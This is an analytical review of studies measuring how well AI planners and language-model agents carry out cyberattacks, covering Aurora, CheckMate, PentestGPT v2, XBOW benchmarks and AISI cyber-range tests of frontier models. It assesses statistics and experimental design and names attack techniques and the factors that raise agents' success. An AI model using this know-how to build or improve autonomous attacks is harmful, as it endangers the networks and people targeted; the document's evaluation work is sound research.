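The number of separate categories that each technique used could also have differed between the two vocabularies, but it was the same for 14 of the 16 techniques. Varunsegar discounted one of the other two because the technique had never worked in the tests and its entry relied on a placeholder. For the remaining technique, the nine categories drew a real distinction that the five did not. Even this difference concerns how someone classifies the conditions after translation. To find out which vocabulary leads to fewer mistakes, a researcher would have to run the model on the same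 documentation with each vocabulary and compare the errors. The permission case suggests that the number of categories may matter less than knowing which distinctions are real, because Varunsegar could express the missing condition within the five categories once the two runs had exposed the problem.

The planner's chain also got a perfect score for agreement with a typical four-step attack that Varunsegar wrote out, based on the order of tactics in ATT&CK. But Varunsegar had selected the four techniques to fit that storyline, and had given one action an extra precondition, unsupported by the test records, so that the steps would come out in the intended order. One of the four steps had failed in all eleven of its tests, even though the chain used correct notation, the planner accepted it, and it matched the reference completely.

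## Do the generated plans work when they are run?

Only a test run can expose a failing step of that kind. Wang, Li and colleagues ran 250 of Aurora's plans, one for each threat report in their evaluation, on a laboratory network of 15 machines. They scored each plan by whether it reached given attack goals, such as moving from one machine to another and doing damage. They compared Aurora's plans with 28 attack sequences from Caldera, 23 from PurpleSharp (another emulation tool) and eight plans written by MITRE's experts.

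All 250 of Aurora's plans reached one of the goals, which appears to be moving between machines, and 148 (59.2%) reached another, which appears to be doing damage. These figures measure execution success for whole plans, so they don't separate plans that missed a goal because a step failed from plans that had no step aimed at that goal.

The same ambiguity makes the comparison with the other three sources hard to interpret. Aurora's planner works from a description of the target, so its plans suited the network from the start. MITRE's experts wrote their plans to reproduce particular groups. If a group only stole data, a faithful plan would include no steps that do damage, and would miss that goal even if it ran without errors.

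### What a perfect score covers

Wang, Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100% for the 250 successes in 250 attempts. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so the lower limit is the success rate at which 250 successes in a row would have a 2.5% chance. If each plan works with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is p²⁵⁰, which equals 0.025 when p is about 0.985. For 148 successes in 250, the interval is 52.8% to 65.4%.

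Small samples give much wider intervals. If all eight of MITRE's plans had reached a goal, the same calculation would put the lower limit for the true success rate at only about 63% (0.025 to the power 1/8).

The interval allows for the chance that the next few hundred plans, made in the same way and run on the same network, would do slightly worse than the first 250. It doesn't apply to any other network. If Ana's employer draws up 250 routes through her building and she completes every one, that is good evidence that route 251 will work, but not that a route through the building across the street will, since the locks there may be different. Counting networks instead of plans gives one success in one trial. The formula's lower limit is then 0.025 to the power 1, so the interval would run from 2.5% to 100%.

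Even for the same network, the lower limit may be below 98.5%. The formula is valid only if plans succeed or fail independently, but all 250 draw on one library, and a planner that favors low-effort steps may keep choosing the same few. If every plan used the same step to move between machines, and that step happened to work on this network, the 250 successes would amount to one independent success.

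### Do the steps depend on one another?

A plan could also reach its goal while most of its steps had nothing to do with one another, like the scripts that gain higher privileges only to open a calculator. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore measured how closely the steps in a plan are connected. A causal connection exists when the effect of one step supplies a precondition of a later one. Ana's original plan has five of them:

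| Earlier step | What it supplies | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the card | Ana has the card | Unlock the door |
| Walk to the office | Ana is at the door | Unlock the door |
| Walk to the office | Ana is at the door | Enter the office |
| Unlock the door | The door is unlocked | Enter the office |
| Enter the office | Ana is in the office | Pick up the parcel |

They also checked whether steps share arguments, meaning they refer to the same thing, such as the card. Shared arguments are weaker evidence of a connection. For example, "collect the card" and "admire the card" share an argument, but no later step depends on admiring the card.

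According to Varunsegar, two of Aurora's nine categories of condition account for 70.1% of the causal connections in its plans. One concerns the programs through which an attacker issues commands, and the other concerns the files an attacker delivers to the target. Some of these connections may be less informative than they look. If the table for Ana's building listed "Ana is in the building" as a precondition of every indoor action, the step where she enters through the front door would be connected to all of those actions, even if she could do them in any order. A step that gives an attacker a working foothold is likewise connected to most of the steps after it.

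Mistakes in the labels also affect the measures, because the measures count connections between stated conditions. Varunsegar added a precondition to the four-step chain to fix the order, and it would count as a connection even though the second technique works without the first. To check whether a connection is real, a tester would have to skip the earlier step, run the rest of the plan and see whether the later step fails.

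### A competing team runs Aurora's scripts

Choi and colleagues provide the main outside check on Aurora. They chose ten threat reports that Wang, Li and colleagues had used to measure how well plans match reports, because each one names ATT&CK techniques explicitly. They ran Aurora's published scripts for those reports in the Windows environment that Aurora's developers supply. They also gave the reports to their own system and ran its plans in the same environment.

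| | Aurora | Choi and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps in a plan | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| Steps that worked at the first attempt | 60.72% | 32.90% |
| Steps that worked in the end | 60.72% | 65.17% |
| Agreement with the reports' techniques (F1) | 26.07% | 30.57% |

The percentages for working steps correspond to 150 of Aurora's 247 steps and 189 of the 290 steps from Choi and colleagues' system. Across the ten plans, Aurora's results range from 48% to 67%, while the other system's vary more widely, from 43% to 83%.

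Choi and colleagues conclude that their system outperforms Aurora, but its lead of 4.45 percentage points is too small to support that. Even if every step were an independent trial, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points either way. Steps in one plan tend to fail together, so the real margin is probably larger. Their system had the higher share of working steps on five of the ten reports, Aurora had the higher share on four, and they tied on one.

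The comparison also favors Choi and colleagues' system because it could rewrite failed steps, while Aurora's scripts ran as published. Their system may also write a stand-in when it cannot carry out a step, and a stand-in that runs without an error would presumably count as a success. Choi and colleagues do not report how many of the 189 working steps were stand-ins. They also do not explain how they scored the points at which Aurora's scripts wait for a person to act. Finally, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and say that Aurora's developers used OpenAI's o3, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a system's design from the effect of its model.

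Choi and colleagues built the rival system, so they have a reason to find fault with Aurora. But they used reports and an environment that Aurora's developers had chosen, and they published the first-attempt figure, on which Aurora did almost twice as well as their own system. They attribute that gap to Aurora's library of commands already known to work. The figure of roughly 61% for Aurora is therefore credible for the scripts they ran, but those scripts may not represent the system in the final paper.

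### Which Aurora did they test?

Choi and colleagues say that Aurora moves on after a failed step, but the version of the Aurora paper they cite, the one accepted for ACNS 2026, describes it planning again. An old draft therefore does not explain the disagreement.

The more likely explanation is that the published scripts differ from the system in the paper. A script is a fixed list of steps, so unless it can call the planner while it runs, it can only continue or stop when a step fails. The ten scripts in the rerun are also shorter, averaging 24.7 steps, compared with 55.2 for the plans in Aurora's paper.

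If this explanation is right, the rerun tested Aurora without its ability to replan after a failure. Replanning might have let some plans continue by another route. It would not necessarily have raised the share of working steps, because the failed attempt still counts and the new route may also contain failures. No published test runs the same Aurora plans with and without replanning, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

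### How a plan can succeed when many of its steps fail

Aurora's 100% is the share of plans that reached a goal, and its 60.72% is the share of individual steps that worked, so the two figures are compatible. The 60.72% is close to the 59.2% of plans that reached the harder goal only by coincidence, since it measures steps rather than plans.

Suppose Ana has a ten-step plan for fetching her parcel. She needs only five of the steps. The other five copy what an earlier visitor did, such as reading the notice board and buying a coffee, and nothing else depends on them. On Monday the notice board is gone, the coffee machine is broken, and two more of the copied steps fail, but Ana still gets her parcel with six of the ten steps working. On Tuesday all five copied steps work, and she collects the card and walks to the office, but the door will not unlock. She cannot enter or pick up the parcel,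 even though seven of the ten steps worked.

Aurora's plans can include steps copied from the threat report that don't help reach the goal, because its planner earns a reward for matching the report either way. A failed step may also be harmless because the test network already meets the condition the step was supposed to create.

Real plans are far from strict chains in which each step needs the one before. If 60.72% of steps work, independently of one another, a chain of 25 essential steps would succeed about once in 260,000 attempts (0.6072²⁵). If plans succeed regularly at that rate of step failure, then either many of the steps are unnecessary for the goal or the failures are concentrated in a few bad plans.

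Choi and colleagues' main experiment, on 11 Korean government reports, measured both the share of steps that worked and the share of plans that reached the attacker's final goal for the same system. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, plans averaged 27.3 steps, and 69.63% of steps worked at the first attempt and 84.22% after rewriting. The share after rewriting ranged from 69% to 96% across reports. Plans for all 11 reports reached the final goal, which was usually sending data out of the network and in a few cases encrypting files. If all 27 steps had been essential, fewer than one plan in a hundred would have reached its goal at a success rate of 84.22% per step.

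They also defined success leniently, counting a goal as achieved if the plan contained a step of the right type and that step ran successfully. A plan could meet this standard by sending out a file that the experimenters had placed at a known location, even if the earlier steps didn't find the file or gain permission to read it. This is like judging Ana on whether she carried out a parcel that the owner had left in the lobby. A stricter test would place the file where only a successful intrusion could reach it.

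A single fault can be counted as many failures, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. In one of the Korean cases, an early step meant to let the attacker issue commands failed, and so did every later step that relied on it. Across all the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Choi and colleagues recorded 476 failed steps, and rewriting fixed 156 of them, about a third. Just over half of the failures were commands the model had written incorrectly. About a quarter came from unmet prerequisites, including the failure of an earlier step.

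The findings also depend on how each study decides that a step worked. Choi and colleagues rely on the result Caldera returns after each command, such as an error code, but a command can finish without an error and still not achieve its purpose. Varunsegar was more careful and chose tests that visibly change the machine, so an observer can confirm the change afterwards.

### Do the plans resemble the attacks in the reports?

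Choi and colleagues measure how closely a plan resembles the attack in its report by comparing the set of techniques in the plan with the set that the report names. Precision is the share of the plan's techniques that also appear in the report. Recall is the share of the report's techniques that appear in the plan. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a report lists five actions an earlier visitor took in Ana's building, and Ana's plan contains four actions, two of them on the list. Precision is 2/4 = 50%, recall is 2/5 = 40%, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 44%. Ana could raise recall to 100% by listing fifty actions in her plan, including all five from the report, but precision would drop to 10% and F1 to about 18%. A plan needs reasonably high precision and recall to get a high F1.

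On the ten shared reports, Aurora had an F1 of 26.07% and Choi and colleagues' system had 30.57%. On average, Aurora's plans were slightly more precise (about 29% against 27%), while the other system's plans covered more of the reports (35% recall against 24%). Choi and colleagues calculated these F1 scores from the average precision and recall. Calculating F1 for each plan and averaging the ten scores gives 24.9% for Aurora and 28.4% for their system. Their system leads by either method, but it had the higher score on six of the ten reports, which is too few to establish a general advantage.

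Both scores are low partly because of the choice of reports. Choi and colleagues' system had an F1 of 60.50% on the longer, more detailed Korean reports, about twice its score on the other ten. A report that lists few techniques can also produce extreme scores. One of the ten lists only five, and Aurora's plan for it contained none of them, so its F1 was zero. Yet 22 of that plan's 33 steps worked, which ties for the best rate among Aurora's ten plans, so a plan can evidently work well without resembling the report.

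F1 can also understate how closely a plan resembles a report. In one run on a Korean report, the plan and the report shared 19 techniques, while two appeared only in the plan and 35 only in the report, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 35%. Choi and colleagues found that the model had merged some of the missing techniques into others. For example, the step that compressed files also gathered them in one place, but only one of the two techniques was counted.

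In other respects the measure is too generous. It ignores order, so a plan that used the reported techniques in reverse order would still get a full score. It also counts every technique in the plan, including those whose steps failed when run. A team that needs to rehearse the attack faithfully would also have to check the order of the techniques and whether each step worked.

### The effect of the laboratory

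Whether a step works can depend more on the laboratory conditions than on the quality of the plan. For their main experiment, Choi and colleagues built an isolated network of three Windows machines and switched off the security software so that the results would depend only on the plans. They also installed whatever each report's attack required, such as a web server or a shared folder. This is a sensible way to compare language models, but the 84.22% success rate was measured on machines without their main automatic defence.

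Choi and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as adequately secured, because it passed 91% of the items on a Korean government security checklist. But the two ordinary machines had no firewall switched on and lacked the latest security patches. The server lacked current patches and antivirus software, and it also failed an item on screen-saver settings. The checklist gives a missing antivirus program the same weight as a screen-saver setting, so a network can score high and still be easy to attack. Choi and colleagues do not state whether security software was on during the rerun with Aurora's scripts.

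Varunsegar left the security software running, on a single virtual machine with Windows 11. The results differ sharply between techniques:

| What the technique does | Trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs commands with a built-in scripting tool | 22 | 21 |
| Makes a program start at login | 1 | 1 |
| Runs commands through shared folders meant for administrators | 4 | 3 |
| Schedules a program to run later | 12 | 2, and 2 in part |
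| Reads login details from the machine's memory | 11 | 0 |
| Runs code inside another program | 13 | 0 |

Two more techniques, creating a user account and sending data out over an existing connection, failed in every trial, bringing the total to four of the 16.

Security software caused some of these failures. It blocked 11 of the 13 attempts to run code inside another program, recognising them as known attacks. The other two failed because of a network problem and a lack of access rights. Attempts to read login details from memory failed mostly because of insufficient rights or missing files, though the security software stopped at least one. Half of the trials with scheduled programs also failed because of insufficient rights. Varunsegar leaves it to future work to repeat the trials with the security software switched off, and until then nobody can say how many of the failures the software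 caused.

Comparing these results with the 84.22% would therefore be misleading. Varunsegar deliberately included tests that were likely to fail, used well-known public tests that security products are built to recognise, and had no system for rewriting a failed step. The trials were also all run on one machine, including those of a technique meant to reach another machine. The results do show that a technique can be documented, have a plausible entry in a planner's library and still never work on an ordinary protected computer.

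They also change what the planner's score means in the same study. The planner found plans for 13 of the 16 techniques, although only 12 had ever worked. Three of the four that always failed had no action in the library, so the planner correctly found no plan for them. The fourth was reading login details from memory. Varunsegar kept an action for it, with a placeholder condition stating that the memory was accessible. The planner treated that condition as met, so it found a plan for a technique that had never worked.

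Without the placeholder, the score would be 12 out of 16, or 75% instead of 81.3%. The technique is also the third step of the four-step chain. Varunsegar tested each technique separately and never ran the chain from start to finish. Even 75% overstates how often the techniques work, because a technique counts as successful if it works once. Scheduling a program, for example, counts as successful with two clean successes in twelve trials.

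## Does a separate planner add anything to a capable AI agent?

Choi and colleagues could not tell from their rerun whether Aurora's planner helped, because the two systems they compared differed in both language model and design. The same problem affects research on AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out, reads the result and decides what to do next. Such an agent already does some planning, without needing a library of actions or a full description of the target.

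### What a planner could add

An agent usually keeps track of its work mainly through the text of its own session, which grows with every step. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing agents. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool, misused one or misread its output. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but lost track of a password it had found, committed too early to one line of attack, or kept gathering information without acting on it.

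A classical planner deals with some of these failures directly. It keeps the known conditions in a separate list, which a person can read to see why a step was available. An agent can also keep notes, but it may not use them. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that often wrote notes but read them back in only two of its recorded runs. A planner has to check its list at every step, because the list determines what it can do next.

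The drawback is that the list and the library are never complete. If the table for Ana's building has no action for asking a colleague to open the door, the planner will never include that step in a plan, even if it would be obvious to a person in the corridor. An agent with general knowledge might think of it.

Language models have also become much better at planning. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine of them with Fast Downward, a classical planner, on five kinds of task and concluded that the models still needed a planner's help to perform consistently. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) tested newer models on 360 newly written tasks and checked every answer with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best classical planner solved 234, while GPT-5 did about as well as the planners.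 The models did worse when arbitrary labels replaced the meaningful names, though Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive.

These results measure whether plans are valid when the world is fully described. They do not show how well a model tracks conditions it has to discover from long, messy tool output.

### CheckMate against Claude Code

CheckMate, which Wang, Shi and colleagues presented in December 2025, uses a classical planner to direct a language-model agent. The planner keeps a list of known conditions and works out which prepared actions could come next. A language model picks one, the agent carries it out, and a model or a set of rules adds new conditions to the list based on the result.

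CheckMate therefore doesn't need the full description of the target that Aurora requires. But its planner makes fewer of the decisions than Aurora's, because until it finds a complete route to the goal, it only supplies options for a language model to choose from. Like many earlier attack models, CheckMate's published procedure never removes a condition that has stopped being true.

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 targets from a public collection of deliberately vulnerable applications, each in its own container (an isolated environment that behaves like a small separate machine). They defined 11 milestones, and 88% of CheckMate's attempts reached the seventh, an interactive session on the target with an ordinary user's rights. Among the existing systems they tested, only Claude Code (Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.5) regularly got past the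 fourth milestone.

CheckMate's reported improvement over Claude Code is more than 20%. If that refers to the seventh milestone, which CheckMate reached in 88% of attempts, Claude Code reached it in at most 73% for a relative improvement (88 ÷ 1.2) or 68% for one in percentage points (88 − 20).

The researchers judged the milestones by hand, comparing each run with the known solution. They do not mention hiding from the judges which system produced each run. This matters more for a milestone such as finding several possible weaknesses than for the seventh, which only requires checking whether a session on the target exists.

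The choice of targets is a more serious limitation. Most targets contain a single vulnerable application, so reaching the seventh milestone largely means finding and using one flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the targets may offer no route to the later milestones, which include gaining higher privileges and moving to another machine. A planner should help most with long sequences of steps that have many dependencies, which these targets seldom require.

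On 20 tasks that both systems solved, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes per task. This was 53% cheaper and 54% faster than Claude Code, which implies about $1.45 and 17 minutes for Claude Code. The comparison excludes failed attempts, which can cost more than successful ones. In *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026), another coding agent's failed attempts cost $0.51 on average, compared with $0.15 for its successful ones. CheckMate's cost saving across all tasks could therefore be larger or smaller than 53%.

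CheckMate was also more consistent. When Wang, Shi and colleagues ran each task three times, it succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded all three times on 75% of the tasks. Requiring three successes makes the difference look larger than it is for a single run. If each Claude Code run succeeds independently with the same probability, that probability is about 91%, since 0.91³ ≈ 0.75.

If these were the same 20 tasks, the 25-point gap comes from five tasks. If two equally reliable systems differed on five tasks, all five differences would favor the same system about one time in 16 (2 × 0.5⁵). The costs are better evidence that CheckMate is steadier, since its costs typically varied by about 13% of the average between runs and Claude Code's by 45%.

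### The planner or the prepared actions?

CheckMate also had prepared actions, which Claude Code lacked. These actions cover thousands of functions of specialised security tools, with most of each command already written. Claude Code tended to write its own scripts instead of using such tools. CheckMate's advantage could therefore come from the planner, the prepared actions or both.

An ablation study, which removes or replaces one part of a system at a time, can separate such causes. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared CheckMate with Claude Code alone and with two modified versions of Claude Code. One could look up tool documentation, and the other kept a structured plan in a file. Each version attempted 20 tasks three times. A March 2026 edition of Wang, Shi and colleagues' paper includes a chart of the median costs and times, which read as follows in the order of its legend:

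| | No planning aid | Agent keeps a plan file | Classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added tool knowledge | $1.43, 12.7 min | $1.11, 10.6 min | Not tested |
| Documentation to look up | $0.86, 11.8 min | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prepared actions | Not tested | Not tested | $0.56, 6.9 min |

CheckMate differs from every other version in both its tool knowledge and its planning, so the study cannot isolate the planner's effect. To do that, it would also need to test an agent that has the prepared actions but chooses among them freely.

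Adding the separate savings gives a rough estimate for an agent with both aids but no classical planner. Looking up documentation saved $0.57 and the plan file saved $0.32, so the combined agent would cost $0.54, slightly less than CheckMate. Medians need not add up this way, but the costs show no clear saving from the planner. The same calculation for time gives 9.7 minutes, well above CheckMate's 6.9. That difference may come from the planner or from the prepared commands, which reduce the agent's trial and error.

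All four versions obtained a session on the target at least once, so the study mostly concerns efficiency. It doesn't explain why CheckMate got further than Claude Code on the 120 targets.

Deng and colleagues did add tool knowledge and planning separately, in a system of their own called PentestGPT v2. Its planning component is not a classical planner. It searches a tree of possible attacks and estimates how difficult each branch looks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the results were:

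| Version | Web challenges solved (of 104) | Single machines fully compromised (of 13) | Machines compromised in one network (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool knowledge | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With planning as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With a separate memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

On the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, tool knowledge added more than planning (14 points against 9). On the network, where attacks took five to ten steps, tool knowledge added nothing, while planning and memory added one machine each. This is consistent with planning mattering more in longer attacks, but one extra machine in one network is weak evidence. The study also added the components in one fixed order, so its results can't establish what planning would have added without the tools.

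### A stronger agent to compare with

The basic agent in that table was a weak starting point. Dhakal and colleagues at Kroda Labs ran Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, on the same 104 web challenges, known as XBOW. An agent solves a challenge by retrieving a hidden piece of text that only a successful attack can reach. With GPT-5.2 and no security-specific additions, Codex solved 79.8% of the challenges on average.

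PentestGPT v2's components added 31 percentage points over the basic agent, but 5.2 over Codex. The 5.2 may overstate the lead, because PentestGPT v2's 85% was the best of three trials. Its average was 83%, which would leave it 3.2 points ahead, or about three challenges.

Dhakal and colleagues made a similar comparison for MAPTA, which divides the work among several specialised agents. With GPT-5, MAPTA solved 76.9% of the challenges and Codex solved 67.3%. The researchers took both rivals' scores from published papers instead of rerunning the systems, and they had to repair about 40 of the 104 targets, so the conditions were not identical.

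Such a gap also depends on which simple agent a researcher chooses as the baseline. With the same GPT-5 model, two other coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, averaged 53.4% and 50%, so MAPTA's lead would have been about 24 points over OpenCode and 27 over Pi.

Changing the model made a larger difference than adding specialised software to Codex would have. Codex rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 92.3% with GPT-5.5. Dhakal and colleagues also raised the spending limit for each challenge from $0.75 to $5, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 challenges (86%) for $0.75 or less. A simple agent with a newer model can therefore outperform an elaborate system with an older one. A planner could add at most 7.7 points to Codex with GPT-5.5 on this benchmark.

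The model alone doesn't explain performance either. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 in a different agent program instead of Claude Code, then ran Claude Code with OpenAI's o4-mini instead of Sonnet 4.5. Neither combination reached even the third milestone on any task. Most of the older systems in their comparison also ran on o4-mini, so those systems' poor results may be due as much to the model as to their designs.

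### Elaborate designs under common conditions

Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and two simple coding agents on the same model, DeepSeek v3.2, so that differences between models would not affect the comparison. Each of the 15 attempted 22 of the XBOW challenges twice, for 660 runs in all. A success earned 2, 3 or 5 points depending on difficulty, and the maximum score was 130. The 13 systems scored between 18 and 88. The simple agents, built on Kimi CLI and Claude Code with short instructions, scored 72 and 69, each outscoring nine of the 13 systems.

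Four specialised systems did better than both simple agents, so elaborate designs can help. But keeping an explicit plan did not reliably put a system among them:

| System | How it organises its plan | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | One line of steps, with several agents trying different attacks in parallel | 88 |
| LuaN1ao | Graph of tasks, updated as results arrive | 83 |
| Simple agent on Kimi CLI | No separate plan | 72 |
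| VulnBot | Graph of tasks within three fixed phases | 27 |
| PentestGPT | Tree of tasks | 18 |

Two of the 13 systems extend coding agents that were also tested in a simple version, so comparing each system with its simple version comes close to a controlled test. The system built on Kimi CLI scored 77 against 72 for the simple version, and the one built on Claude Code scored 68 against 69. Solving one more medium challenge in both runs would add 6 points, so neither difference means much.

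Extra knowledge did not reliably help either. When Peng and colleagues removed the stored reference material from six systems, three improved, including LuaN1ao, which rose from 83 to 90. They attribute this to retrieved text that did not match the target. In CheckMate's ablation, however, looking up documentation made Claude Code cheaper, so the value of reference material seems to depend on how well it fits the task.

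Peng and colleagues' sample covers only web challenges, includes neither CheckMate nor any other classical planner, and contains few tasks that need a long chain of steps. On one challenge that required combining several flaws, only about one run in six completed the chain.

Deng and colleagues surveyed 28 systems and tested five on all 104 XBOW challenges. Better models raised every system's score but did not steadily narrow the gap between designs. The five systems solved between 27% and 39% of the challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with the newer GPT-5. Deng and colleagues conclude that differences between designs shrink by more than half as models improve. By their figures, however, the best system's relative lead over the worst fell by just under half, from 44% to 22.5%, and the gap in percentage points fell only from 12 to 9. Four of the systems later ran with GPT-5.2 in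 its extended reasoning mode and solved between 50% and 61%, a gap of 11 points.

### Adding a planner to one agent

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of an agent, all running on GPT-5, on 30 of the XBOW challenges, and ran each one three times per challenge. The first version worked alone. The second had an evaluator that could reject a proposed step before the agent ran it. The third also had a planner, itself a language model, which explored the target and wrote a plan before the attack began.

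| Version | Challenges solved at least once (of 30) | Successful runs (of 90) | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 19 | 45 | $0.90 | 337 seconds |
| With evaluator | 19 | 50 | $0.64 | 799 seconds |
| With evaluator and planner | 19 | 53 | $0.59 | 926 seconds |

The planner did not help the agent solve a wider range of challenges. The agent succeeded slightly more often with it, but a difference of three runs in 90 could easily be chance. Bouchari and colleagues call the planner the component with the largest benefit. That is true for the number of steps, but the evaluator had a larger benefit for successful runs and cost. Claude Code, running on the stronger Opus 4.5 model, also solved 19 challenges, with only one attempt at each.

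The failures help explain why planning made so little difference. The planner identified the right kind of flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the agent exploited all but four of those. In the other seven challenges, no part of the system identified the flaw. A classical planner would have the same problem, because it can only arrange actions and conditions that a person or a model has already identified.

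Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, found a related problem in older, stalled runs. The agents had evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a specific attack to try. Lovelace and colleagues attribute this to weak planning and commitment rather than lost memory. A classical planner would help here only if its library contained the missing step and the evidence had been translated into the right conditions. In CheckMate, a language model does much of that translation.

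Lovelace and colleagues also report that agents have become more capable over time, but they cannot say why, because the models, the surrounding software, the degree of autonomy and the handling of memory all changed together. No test has yet isolated what a classical planner adds to a current agent. CheckMate's results date from the time of Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have surpassed, and the later comparisons of penetration-testing agents did not include a classical planner.

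## What would show that an AI system can attack a real network?

An intruder in a real organisation starts without knowing the network's layout, has to cross several machines, and may face active defenders. Most of the tests described so far lack at least two of these difficulties. Six kinds of evidence come progressively closer to these conditions.

| Evidence | What it supports | What may still go wrong |
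|---|---|---|
| A valid plan | The steps fit together as described | The descriptions may be false, so steps may fail when run |
| A run in a known laboratory | The steps work on that network | The system may get lost in a network that nobody has described to it |
| An isolated security puzzle | The system can find and use a weakness by itself | It may be unable to link many such steps across machines |
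| An unfamiliar network of several machines | It can find and complete a long route | Alarms, security software or staff may stop it |
| A defended network in a laboratory | It can get past those defences | Real networks have other defences, other software and people at work |
| A real incident | An attack on a real target succeeded | People may have done the hard parts, or the target may have been weak |

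Aurora's 250 runs are evidence of the second kind, and CheckMate's tests on single-application targets are mostly evidence of the third. The order is not strict, because a laboratory network can be much harder to break into than a real company with weak passwords. A real incident may therefore reveal less about a system's skill than a good test does.

### From single puzzles to whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models with both puzzles and cyber ranges, which are isolated networks built for practising or measuring attacks and defence. In its puzzles, as in the XBOW challenges, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a vulnerable system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles. A year earlier, no model could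 solve any of them.

AISI warns that even expert puzzles test skills in isolation, and its own results support this. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* includes six puzzles that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time on a small computing budget, and the sixth every time on a larger one, but it completed AISI's main range in only three of ten attempts. The range takes longer than any of the puzzles, which may explain part of the gap, but someone who had seen only the puzzle results would have expected GPT-5.5 to do much better on the range.

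That range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. In both, the model is given a goal and has to work out how to reach it.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. When models were limited to 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for the oldest model, GPT-4o, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

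A larger computing budget also helped. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get this benefit. The relationship was log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps:

steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

In AISI's April comparison, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. A model that fails at one token budget may therefore succeed at a larger one, and published results are comparable only if their budgets match.

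Step counts can make a model look closer to success than it is, because the later steps take longer. The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but the study estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full range (43%). The 14-hour estimate is uncertain, since AISI's other publications put the same range at 20 hours. On the industrial range, the newest models in the study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

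### What ten attempts can show

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version of the model succeeded in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure either success rate well.

The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts, and about 26% to 88% for six in ten. Any true success rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both results. For example, a model with a true rate of 45% would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about 27% of the time, and in six or more about 26% of the time.

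In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the same range. It completed the range once in ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier tests had completed it six and seven times, according to CAISI (2026).

| Model | Completions in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
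|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| Best result by July 2026 | 7 | 35% to 93% |

Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap. Kimi K3's interval overlaps slightly with the best model's, but the difference between them is probably real. If their eight combined successes were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, a gap of six or more would appear only about 2% of the time. For the two versions of Mythos Preview, which had nine successes combined, the same calculation gives a 37% chance of a gap of three or more, so that difference could easily be luck.

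Such counts can easily shift. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave AISI's first result for GPT-5.5 as two completions in ten attempts, and AISI's later post gave three. Chance could easily produce a difference of one success in ten.

Better evidence suggests that the later Mythos Preview was stronger. It completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while the first version never completed it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and estimated that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. An earlier version had performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that people disagreed publicly about Mythos partly because they were discussing different versions and partly because models were already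 close to the maximum score on older benchmarks.

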